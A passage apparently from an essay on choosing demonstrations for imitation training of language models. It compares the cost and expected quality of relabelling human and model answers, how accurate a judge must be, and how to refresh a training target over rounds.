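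With 200 comparisons per task, the estimate is accurate to within about 7 percentage points. Twenty tasks would need 4,000 comparisons. These would take 67 hours at a minute each, but if each required an expert review at GDPval's estimate of $86, they would cost $344,000. The trainer also has to check the judges' accuracy and repeat the process for each much stronger model.

A judge can instead relabel every pair by deciding which answer is better, as in Argilla's re-rating of the Orca data, which reversed about one label in six. This takes more work than judging a sample, but it can use good answers from both sides. The table compares relabelling with other ways of selecting answers to imitate, using the three-grade example. Its figures hold if the judge is perfect and the grades of different answers to a prompt are independent.

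| Answers the trainer keeps | Poor | Adequate | Excellent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human answer | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| One model answer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| The better of one human and one model answer | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| The best of four human answers | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| The better of two model answers | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 1.74 |

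The human answer is better in only 16% of pairs, yet including it raises the average from 1.40 to 1.58. If the judge picks the better answer only 70% of the time, the average is 1.35, slightly below the 1.40 from always taking the model's answer. The judge has to be right about 76% of the time to break even. When both answers come from the model, any judge who does better than chance improves the average.

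Assuming that a model's answers are independent of each other makes the model look better than it is. If it misunderstands the chemistry of bread, its second answer will probably repeat the mistake, while a baker's answer could correct it. Human answers are most useful on prompts where the model fails consistently, and a trainer can look for those prompts before paying anyone to write.

In this example, the human answers still average only 1.25 after the poor ones are removed, which is below the model's average. If the trainer collects answers from three writers per prompt and keeps only the best, 49% of the kept answers are excellent, just short of the model's 50%. With four writers the share rises to 59%, but the trainer pays for four answers and uses one. Damani and colleagues had a cheaper filter for their story experiment because Reddit users had already voted on the stories, but votes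 also reflect length and popularity. A strict filter can also discard much of the variety that makes human writing useful.

A trainer could also adopt the changing target that Chen and colleagues suggested by replacing a demonstration whenever a judge finds a better answer, whoever wrote it. The next round would then use the updated collection. VARL and PARED update the discriminator on the model's latest answers, but this is not enough, because the demonstrations those answers are compared with stay the same.

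Each refresh requires new answers and new judgments, and the judging gets harder as the remaining differences shrink. A mistake can also last, because the next model will imitate any answer wrongly added to the target. The trainer should therefore keep the original human answers, to restore any that a judge replaced by mistake and to measure how much variety the newer target has lost.
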